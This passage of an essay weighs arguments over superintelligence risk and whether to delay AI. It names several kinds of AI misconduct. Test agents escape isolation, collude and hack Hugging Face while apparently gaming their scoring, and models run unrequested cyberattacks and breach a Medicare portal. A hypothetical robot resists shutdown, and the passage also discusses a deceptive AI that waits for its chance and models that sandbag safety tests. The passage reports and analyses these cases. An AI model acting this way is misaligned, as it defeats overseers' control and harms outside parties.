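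She also doubts that countries have to race. In an ordinary arms race, each side wants to finish first because the winner is safer. If the first country to build superintelligence would probably die along with everyone else, it has a selfish reason to hold back even when it does not trust its rivals. This helps only if its leaders believe in the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to be safe and obedient will still race.

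Grace's examples show how strange it is to call restraint treason, though they do not show that restraint is always wise. Her own list includes medical research that regulators held up for decades. A chemist can decline to work on nerve gas, or a company can leave a model untrained, without anybody's permission. Legislators who forbid other people to build something owe them better reasons, but dozens of countries have outlawed reproductive cloning. A couple who had hoped to clone a dead child might think the law cruel without thinking that parliament had betrayed humanity.

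## The view that the worries are overblown, and the evidence on danger

Nobody has built a superintelligence, whereas scientists had already cloned a sheep when parliaments began to outlaw reproductive cloning. Many well-informed people think the fear of superintelligence is mistaken, for various reasons. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear comes from a confused idea of intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to correct its faults along the way. Others care more about who gains from stories of doom than about whether they are true. A person can accept any of these views and reject the rest.

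### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about whether AI might kill everyone. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such debates are a spectator sport, but he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and uses everything on Earth, including people, as raw material.

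Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He also argues that such a system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so even a machine that had read every medical paper would have to wait for the mice in its trial to grow old.

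He also thinks people confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that the ability to reach goals is different from having any particular goal. Humans have both intelligence and a desire for power because natural selection made them compete with one another, but engineers can build a machine that has only the intelligence. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the same argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Orangutans are clever, but they live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating one another.

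Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers the argument about intelligence with a comparison to size. A snake is longer than a person but less tall, so "bigger" is sometimes ambiguous, but a cruise ship is bigger by any measure. Similarly, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last at nearly everything. He cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any given test. He also reminds Pinker of Pinker's 2022 guess that larger models would keep failing at simple problems, and of his doubt a year later that AI would improve exponentially. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*.

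Alexander has the better argument here, because nothing in the idea of a mechanism prevents one mechanism from being better than another at almost everything. But Pinker is right that experiments take time, and this should slow a superintelligence down in medicine or materials science. The delay would be much smaller in software, where an experiment can take seconds.

The size comparison doesn't address Pinker's point about motives. The usual reply is that an AI would not need a taste for power to seek it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only task is to fetch the coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with a harmless goal might still seek them. How strongly real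 systems would do so is an open question. It is easy to imagine a robot that stops work when its owner says so, and engineers could try to train robots to do that.

Pinker also objects that the paperclip machine would have to be brilliant enough to outwit all of humanity and yet too stupid to understand what people meant when they asked for paperclips. This is a good objection to the story as people often tell it, but it is weaker against a machine that understands what people want and aims at something else. A student may know that an exam is supposed to test her understanding of chemistry and still memorise last year's answers, because she is rewarded for her marks. Developers also train AI systems by rewarding them, and cannot yet check reliably what the systems have learned to aim at.

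Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a 2023 statement in which Pinker complained that people who fear AI build long chains of abstract reasoning out of one dubious assumption after another. Each added assumption does make a story less likely. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the whole story has about a 3% chance.

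In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticizes *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. In one of its two endings, an AI hides its aims until people think they have solved alignment, brings cures for most diseases, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone because they are in its way. A story this specific is very unlikely to come true in every detail. But a house can burn down because of faulty wiring, a cigarette or lightning, and showing that each of these is improbable doesn't show that the house is safe. Similarly, people who fear AI need only one of many possible routes to lead to disaster, though they do have to show that the routes are real.

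In early December, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 462* that he did not feel he and Pinker had made progress, though he allowed that this might be his own bias. They disagree less about policy than one would expect. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, points out that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it, and that neither wants to ban it now.

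### LeCun and the limits of language models

LeCun is more dismissive than Pinker. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Part of his reason is that he thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as he told a Paris audience in September (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). These models learn mainly to predict the next word, whereas LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on systems that build an internal picture of their surroundings and use it to anticipate what will happen next.

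In Seoul the following month, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports his view that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development. He expects progress to come gradually and in many fields, so he doesn't think a superhuman machine could suddenly appear and rule everyone. He said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

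The exceptions matter a great deal because people use software to build AI and attackers use it to break into computers. A system that excelled only at software could still help build its successor or shut down a hospital. And if LeCun is right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, the question becomes whether the systems that come after them, including those he is trying to build, will be dangerous. He believes engineers will be able to design limits into those systems from the start, and they may, but nobody can inspect those limits until the systems exist.

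His comparison with jets supports caution about AI more than he seems to intend. An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design, and after a crash, investigators find the cause and make the manufacturer fix the fault. Someone who wants AI to be as safe as aviation should therefore want testing and outside inspection. Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes that killed hundreds of people, a method that works only if the worst accident leaves most of humanity alive.

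LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, but Alexandr Wang, the company's present AI chief, has a very different view. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Wang's warning in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Wang thinks a good outcome is possible, but only if the industry changes course.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products, which is slow. A new model may appear every few months, but hospitals, courts and factories still have to learn how to use it, and how fast they learn depends on how quickly people and institutions can change.

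Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big improvement came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, roughly forty years after the first power stations opened. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a program for predicting sepsis, used by many American hospitals, that missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

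In response to the fear that an AI could turn on people, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will have to perform well on less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones, and that a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail at that stage. They also argue that people can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and keep the means to shut it off, even if they can't be sure of its aims. They would rather make society resilient to attacks and accidents than try to stop dangerous models from spreading.

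The argument is weakest in assuming that an AI has to be widely adopted before it can do much harm. AI companies are the first users of their own models, and they face none of the obstacles that slow adoption in a hospital. If a model helps to build a better one, which helps to build another, a great deal could happen inside one company before the rest of the economy has adopted the technology. Attackers can also use AI to break into the computers of people who never agreed to use it.

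Competition could also weaken the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor count on. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an employee speaking personally imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manage money better than any person could. If human involvement only slows such a company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop supervising it. If this happened everywhere, humans could lose control of the economy even if no AI system had the goal of taking it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that companies will suffer if they let unreliable systems run themselves, and that the law can add to the consequences. This is plausible for systems that fail visibly, but less reassuring for systems that work very well for their owners and badly for everyone else.

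Slow adoption is partly the result of caution. Hospitals are slow to adopt new software because regulators may fine them and patients may sue. Someone who says AI is safe because institutions adopt it slowly cannot consistently ask governments to remove the rules that slow them down.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system able to do nearly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal at all if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment remained unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Their main disagreement is about whether such a system is coming soon. That is a smaller disagreement than the titles of their essays suggest, but the case for slowing down depends on it.

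### Who benefits from talk of doom

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks the public has accepted the industry's story too readily. He finds it odd that there was a political scramble when a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, since people had been giving the same warnings for years. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who make things too complicated for the rest of us to understand. The myth flatters these men even when they are frightening people, because a machine that could end the world would seem to be the work of geniuses. Journalists then assume, in Ball's view, that the people who make the technology know best.

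Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of extinction is convenient for tech executives, whether or not they are sincere, because it draws attention away from the harm AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres and the use of AI in classrooms. The statistician Michael I. Jordan, interviewed by Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term that is fine to discuss occasionally but very harmful when it dominates public debate.

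Ball and Lennard are right that working on a technology does not make someone an authority on the end of the world. But the claim that the industry imposed the story fits the story's history badly. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the more recent one by Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom runs an AI company. The suspicion that executives want safety rules to keep out competitors raises separate questions about how those rules are written. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and thinks Yudkowsky is badly wrong, gives a more believable account of motives in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He sees sincere worry mixed with self-interest and elitism, and says he has found grandiosity in himself as well.

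In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used three survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In general, people remained more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe.

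The experiments concern readers, and legislators face different constraints. A parliamentary committee with six weeks to draft a bill may have to choose between testing for superintelligence and protecting a town's water from a data centre. If it neglects the town, Lennard's complaint about priorities is fair, but the townspeople would still have an interest in not being killed by AI if that danger is real. Many measures address both kinds of harm. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would cover both a discriminatory hiring program and an escaped AI agent, if it defined "serious" sensibly.

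### What researchers believe

People who fear AI often cite surveys of researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* summarises the results, published in 2024. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The average was higher, between 15% and 20%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

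About 85% of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The answers are also old. Even AI Impacts' most recent survey, of 1,580 researchers, dates from 2024, although the group published it only in September 2026, so none of the respondents had seen what AI agents would do in the summer of 2026.

Other forecasters are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with a record of accurate predictions gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the specialists gave 3%. Months of discussion hardly brought the groups closer together. The first group also thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did. That suggests they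 underestimated how fast AI would improve, though it doesn't show they were wrong about extinction.

Pinker thinks none of these numbers means much. In an older essay on his website, he observes that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often the world ends. He calls Alexander's estimate of the risk "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. He has a point, since Alexander's figure has ranged from one in five to one in three. But anyone who says the risk is negligible is also making an estimate, and cannot replay history either. The surveys show that the fear is common among people who understand the technology, but they are very poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

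### What AI agents did in 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence because it happened. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* says that the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, and that the company noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

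METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would score them. This supports Pinker and LeCun, because nothing suggests that the agents wanted to rule anyone. It also supports their critics, because the agents broke into another company in pursuit of a narrow aim, without needing any desire to rule. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that people noticed, stopped the agents and investigated. Their critics can reply that the attack came from a test inside an AI company, before any ordinary institution had adopted the system, and that the company needed a week to recognise its own agents' work.

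In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, reported similar behaviour in simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In this comparison the more capable model exceeded its limits more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend. OpenAI's protective filters were also switched off for the test, and the targets were not real.

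An OpenAI agent also breached an online portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) takes this as proof that the real danger is mundane, and says the companies make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. He may be right about what the companies neglect, since an engineer preoccupied with superintelligence may not check whether a test environment is properly closed. But better containment is also the first thing anyone would want if superintelligence were really coming.

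All these systems acted outside the limits that people had set for them. The harm was real but limited. Nobody reported a death, and people regained control. The incidents do not show that a more capable system would cause a catastrophe, but they do show that AI systems can exceed their limits without being told to.

### Novices in a laboratory

Pinker takes some dangers seriously, including cyberattacks, poorly controlled AI agents and bioterrorism. The worry about bioterrorism is that a chatbot could give an untrained person the skills of a laboratory scientist. Models do well on written biology tests, but practical work also takes steady hands and experience.

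*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes the best test of this so far. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of tasks that together represented a demanding piece of practical biology. The main measure was the share of people who completed the central tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

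This is good news, and it supports the sceptics' view that high test scores don't translate directly into power over the physical world, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. The models also date from the middle of 2025, so a trial with today's models might get a different result.

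### Evidence that would change minds

Repeating the biology trial with several hundred people and current models would give both sides useful evidence. If the AI group still did no better, people who fear engineered pandemics should worry less about amateurs. If it did three times as well, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why society could adapt in time.

Sceptics about loss of control should worry more if an AI outside a test kept working against its operators after they tried to stop it, if researchers found models deliberately doing badly on safety tests to escape restrictions, or if AI systems began to improve their successors much faster than people could examine the results. People who fear catastrophe should worry less if several generations of stronger models broke their limits less and less often, or if rapid progress stopped for some years.

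People who worry about AI may not accept good behaviour as evidence of safety. The AI in *AI 2027* behaves well because it is waiting for its chance, so a model that passed every test could still be treacherous. Sceptics reasonably find this frustrating, since no behaviour could disprove a theory in which both good and bad behaviour are signs of danger. If researchers could read a system's aims from its internal workings, and proved it by correctly finding aims that other researchers had secretly trained into it, then a clean result on a new model would be some evidence that it was safe. Both sides should want that research, and anyone who would reject its results in advance is no longer arguing from evidence.

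### A false alarm is not a betrayal

If the sceptics are right that superintelligence is either impossible or easy to control, much of the caution about it is a waste. In that case, talented people are spending years on a problem that does not exist, patients may wait longer for treatments, and the public is frightened for no reason. These are serious harms, and the people who caused them should admit it.

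They would still not have betrayed anyone, any more than the harbourmaster betrayed the fisherman when her engineer found the hull sound.

If someone responsible for a boat kept it in port for another month after an engineer had passed it as seaworthy, she might still be sincere, but she would be failing in her duty by ignoring his finding. People who restrict AI would fail in the same way if they ignored a long run of reassuring test results.

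The fear is reasonable at present. AI agents have broken out of their tests, and many researchers who know the technology well are afraid of where it is going. Someone who looks at the same evidence and concludes, as LeCun does, that there is nothing to fear can also be sincere. IT之家 reports that Pinker, who finds the doomsday stories preposterous, still wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. If he is right about the danger, a worldwide ban would be a terrible waste, but much of the testing would still be worth paying for.

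## Whether delay costs more lives than it saves

Even good testing can lead to deaths if it delays useful AI. The harbourmaster knew how many people were in the boat and how many were in the water, and her inspection would have caught any flaw. People deciding about AI don't know whether waiting would remove most of the danger, a little of it or none. Any comparison of the lives lost and saved by a delay therefore has to include how much safer the delay would make us.

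### The break-even sum

Suppose *d* people die each year, and advanced AI would prevent a share *f* of those deaths once it was in use. Delaying all of AI's medical benefits by *t* years would then result in about *f* × *d* × *t* additional deaths. This estimate considers only people alive now.

Let *N* be the number of people alive, and *r* the amount by which the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. On average the delay saves *r* × *N* lives, so it saves more than it costs when

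*r* × *N* > *f* × *d* × *t*

The United Nations' 2024 estimates put *N* at about 8.2 billion and *d* at about 62 million. The table shows how many percentage points a delay would have to cut from the risk to break even.

| Length of delay | If AI would prevent a quarter of deaths | If AI would prevent every death |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| One year | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Ten years | 1.9 | 7.6 |

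The smallest of these figures, 0.02 percentage points, is a chance of about 1 in 4,600, which is enough to balance 1.8 million deaths.

Whether a delay would save more lives than it loses depends partly on how large the risk is. Even if AI would have prevented every death during a one-year delay, someone who accepts the 5% risk that many AI researchers gave could justify the delay if it removed about 15% of that risk. Under the same assumption, someone who accepts the forecasters' 0.38% could not justify it, because removing the whole risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. But the same person could support a six-week delay if AI would prevent a quarter of deaths and the delay removed about 6% of the risk. So people who think a catastrophe very unlikely can consistently support short delays while opposing long ones.

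### Counting years instead of lives

This calculation counts every death equally, but most people who die in a given year are old, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a patient whom AI saves from cancer or heart disease gains ten years, the 62 million deaths from a one-year delay amount to 620 million lost years of life, compared with 328 billion from extinction. The break-even reduction in extinction risk then falls from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.19. For a six-week delay, assuming AI would prevent a quarter of deaths, it falls to about 0.005 points.

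This changes if AI could slow ageing. An 85-year-old woman who died a week before the treatment arrived would then lose perhaps centuries of life, much like anyone else who missed it. If everyone who reached the treatment gained the same number of years, that number would cancel out, and the break-even figure would return to about 0.76 points for a year's delay. Slowing ageing would also raise *f*, because ageing underlies most deaths. The loss from delay would therefore be much greater, but no greater than in the simple count of lives, which was based on AI preventing every death.

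### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom warned about superintelligence long before most people had heard of it, but in this paper he argues that high risks may be worth taking. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die without it. He might also do well to wait for a better surgeon, as long as he doesn't wait too long.

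Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. He assumes that superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

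Hardly anyone would accept an operation that killed 97 patients in every 100, even though a 3% chance of 1,400 years has a slightly higher average than a certain 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once, so in a later version of the model he gives extra years less value the more years a person already has.

His model becomes more useful when people can choose the date. Safety research now lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before any adjustment for impatience or fear of risk:

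| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% of what remains | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% of what remains | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% of what remains | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
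| 90% of what remains | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when the danger is great and safety research reduces it slowly but steadily. If the research achieves nothing, waiting only adds deaths, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

The risk can still be very high when the wait ends. In the version that allows for impatience, better lives after the launch and some aversion to risk, the best wait is 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Launching at that point would still carry about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

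The model also greatly overstates the harm of short delays. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that one person in forty dies every year. In a world of 8.2 billion, that is 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. The average is reasonable over a lifetime, but the model has far too many people dying in the first few years, when a short delay would take place.

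The difference matters because waiting is worthwhile, roughly, for as long as another year would reduce the risk by more than the share of people who would die in that year. This is nearly the break-even calculation again, with *f* set to 1. With the actual death rate, Bostrom's equation gives a wait of about eleven years instead of the eight months in the table. The right answer is probably a few years less, since people alive today would grow older while they waited, but it is still much longer than eight months.

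Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning they should move quickly until they can build a system about as capable as people, then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 20%, and about 16 months if it starts at 50%. He also shows that launching early if tests go well and waiting if they don't is better than setting a fixed date, but this policy works only if the people in charge would stop after a bad result.

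He says that none of this settles what governments should do. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he does not claim that this is the right view of ethics all things considered. One reader objected that people also want the world to continue after them. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and would like to reach 65, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

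His age matters because, in Bostrom's analysis, people disagree about timing partly because they have different amounts to lose. An 80-year-old with a bad heart may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old very probably will. If they consider only themselves, the old, the sick and the poor should therefore want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do. But many people also consider others, so a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a grandson may want an earlier one for his grandmother's.

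### How much risk extra income can justify

AI might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) examined how much danger that would justify. In his simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use AI before stopping for good.

Jones values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. At the start, another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption, and its 1% risk brings an expected loss worth 6%, so the planner continues. As people get richer, they value extra income less and staying alive more. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain from growth.

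How long the planner keeps using AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being, however rich they already are, the planner uses AI for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about a third. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk of extinction were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would never start in either case, since the first year's loss of 12% would outweigh its gain of 10%.

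Bostrom, summarising Jones's results, writes that the risk worth taking rises greatly once AI also lowers death rates. A rich person may gain little from another car but a lot from another decade of life. If AI only doubled everyone's remaining years, someone who wanted as many years as possible on average would accept any risk of death below 50%. The economic case for haste is therefore much weaker than the medical one, at least in countries where most people already live comfortably.

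These models are easy to get wrong. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extended Jones's work to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his code had missed some of the best answers, and that the corrected version favoured a pause under some assumptions.

### Medicine during a halt

Both Bostrom's paper and the break-even calculation depend on how much medical progress a delay would lose. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, deny that the choice is "now or never". They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, and Yudkowsky spent several years as an accelerationist. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the patients it was supposed to cure.

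Yudkowsky and Soares argue that sick people would have a better chance if the AI race stopped. Researchers could continue working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and could use AI designed for particular medical problems. People who died before the cures arrived could have their brains preserved, in the hope that later doctors would revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

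The first part of this reply is right. In the sum, *f* should cover only the deaths that the halted systems would have prevented and other medicine would not. If ordinary research and narrow AI could eventually prevent 15% of deaths and superintelligence 40%, *f* is the difference, 25%. Bostrom's model also supports this point. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it.

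The reply fits pacing better than it fits their own ban. A medical laboratory may need far more than eight advanced chips, and a research technique that improves a cancer model may also improve a general one. If their ban made medical researchers apply for permission and stopped them from publishing useful methods, some treatments would come later. Brain preservation is a much weaker comfort, because nobody has revived a preserved brain.

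James Miller, an economist at Smith College, writes in *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me* as a patient whom delay could harm. At 57 he had a stroke caused by a cluster of fragile blood vessels so deep in his brain that surgery would be extremely risky. He lives with constant pain and a risk of a few per cent a year of another stroke, and his greatest fear is that it would leave him conscious but unable to move. He thinks AI could soon make a safe operation possible, but he opposes its progress because he also thinks that AI much cleverer than people would probably wipe them out.

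His doctors gave him conflicting advice. Radiation might lower his risk over several years, but it might fail, and it would not help in the short term. Partly because of what he expects from AI, he leans towards doing nothing for now. If AI kills everyone, a risky treatment will have gained him little, and if AI improves medicine quickly, a much safer one may arrive within a few years. Meanwhile, he uses AI to look for ways to manage his pain.

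Miller has faced the choice in Bostrom's surgery example and chosen to wait. He cannot speak for other patients, some of whom have only months to live and might accept almost any risk. But he has as much to gain from fast AI as nearly anyone, so it would be odd to tell him that people who want to slow it down have abandoned him.

### Rivals who keep going

All these sums depend on the assumption that a delay makes AI safer, which may be false. If one company waits six weeks while its competitors carry on, patients probably lose much less than the figures in the table, because the competitors still develop useful systems. For the same reason, the delay does less to make humanity safer.

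Suppose a careful company leads the race. If it launches now, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and six more months of work would reduce that to 4%. Its closest rival is careless, and if the rival launches first, the chance is 10%. If waiting gives the rival a 10% chance of getting there first, the overall risk falls to 4.6%, and waiting is safer. If it gives the rival a 30% chance, the risk rises to 5.8%. The break-even point is about 17%. A company that races to beat careless rivals needs evidence about how close they are and how carelessly they work.

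Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and leave people less willing to pause when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move research from civilian companies to armies. Governments that signed a treaty might cheat. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, so that when it ended, developers could suddenly train far more powerful systems, and people would have had no practice with the systems in between.

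These dangers weigh more heavily against some delays than others. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions. That needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but leads are only a few months long. A short-term agreement between the United States and China might allow more time if inspectors could check that the largest data centres in both countries were idle. A permanent worldwide ban would prevent more of the racing, but it would need the strongest enforcement and be the hardest to end.

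### Chalk for a falling climber

Some philosophers think that safety measures themselves could make a disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling, so giving it to her means that she breaks her neck instead of an ankle. Their argument about AI has the same form:

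1. Sooner or later there will be a serious safety failure, such as one that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it comes.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve fast enough to prevent the failure altogether, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. They also think that causing harm takes much less precision than preventing it. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, one bad moment might be enough to cause the failure.

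The comparison is flawed because a climber who falls is back on the ground, whereas AI companies still have their models after an accident and can continue from where they were. If nothing else changes, an early disaster does not prevent the later one. Letting it happen helps only if it teaches people something they could not have learned with less harm, or persuades them to stop. Cappelen and colleagues think it is somewhat naive to hope that one failure would end all climbing, though they admit they have no decisive argument against that hope.

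The argument does not support racing to build AI either. Someone who is sure the climber will fall should want her to come down, and Cappelen and colleagues say their conclusion might lead to bans on some research or limits on hardware. The argument is strongest against safety work that makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development, as chalk helps the climber go higher. It doesn't apply in the same way to a delay that gives people time to develop better protections, which is like keeping the climber at four feet while somebody fetches a rope.

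In a related argument, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein suggest that preventing small accidents may remove the warnings that would persuade the public to ban dangerous research, so it might be better to let accidents happen and make use of them. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, take the worry seriously but doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning until it was powerful enough to win.

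Their answer about accidents is convincing, and the moral objection is especially strong for anyone responsible for safety. An engineer who had promised to make a system safe but knowingly left a fault in place so that the deaths would frighten parliament would betray the people who died. Sterri and Skjelbred's own proposal, to use public anger about rapid job losses to win a ban, has a similar difficulty. It may mean letting workers suffer first, and Sterri and Skjelbred admit that mass unemployment could make other catastrophes more likely.

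### A disaster that stops everything

Accelerationists have a self-interested reason to support some caution. John Thornhill's Straits Times column *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could cause a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. If he is right, a few weeks of checks could prevent a years-long halt.

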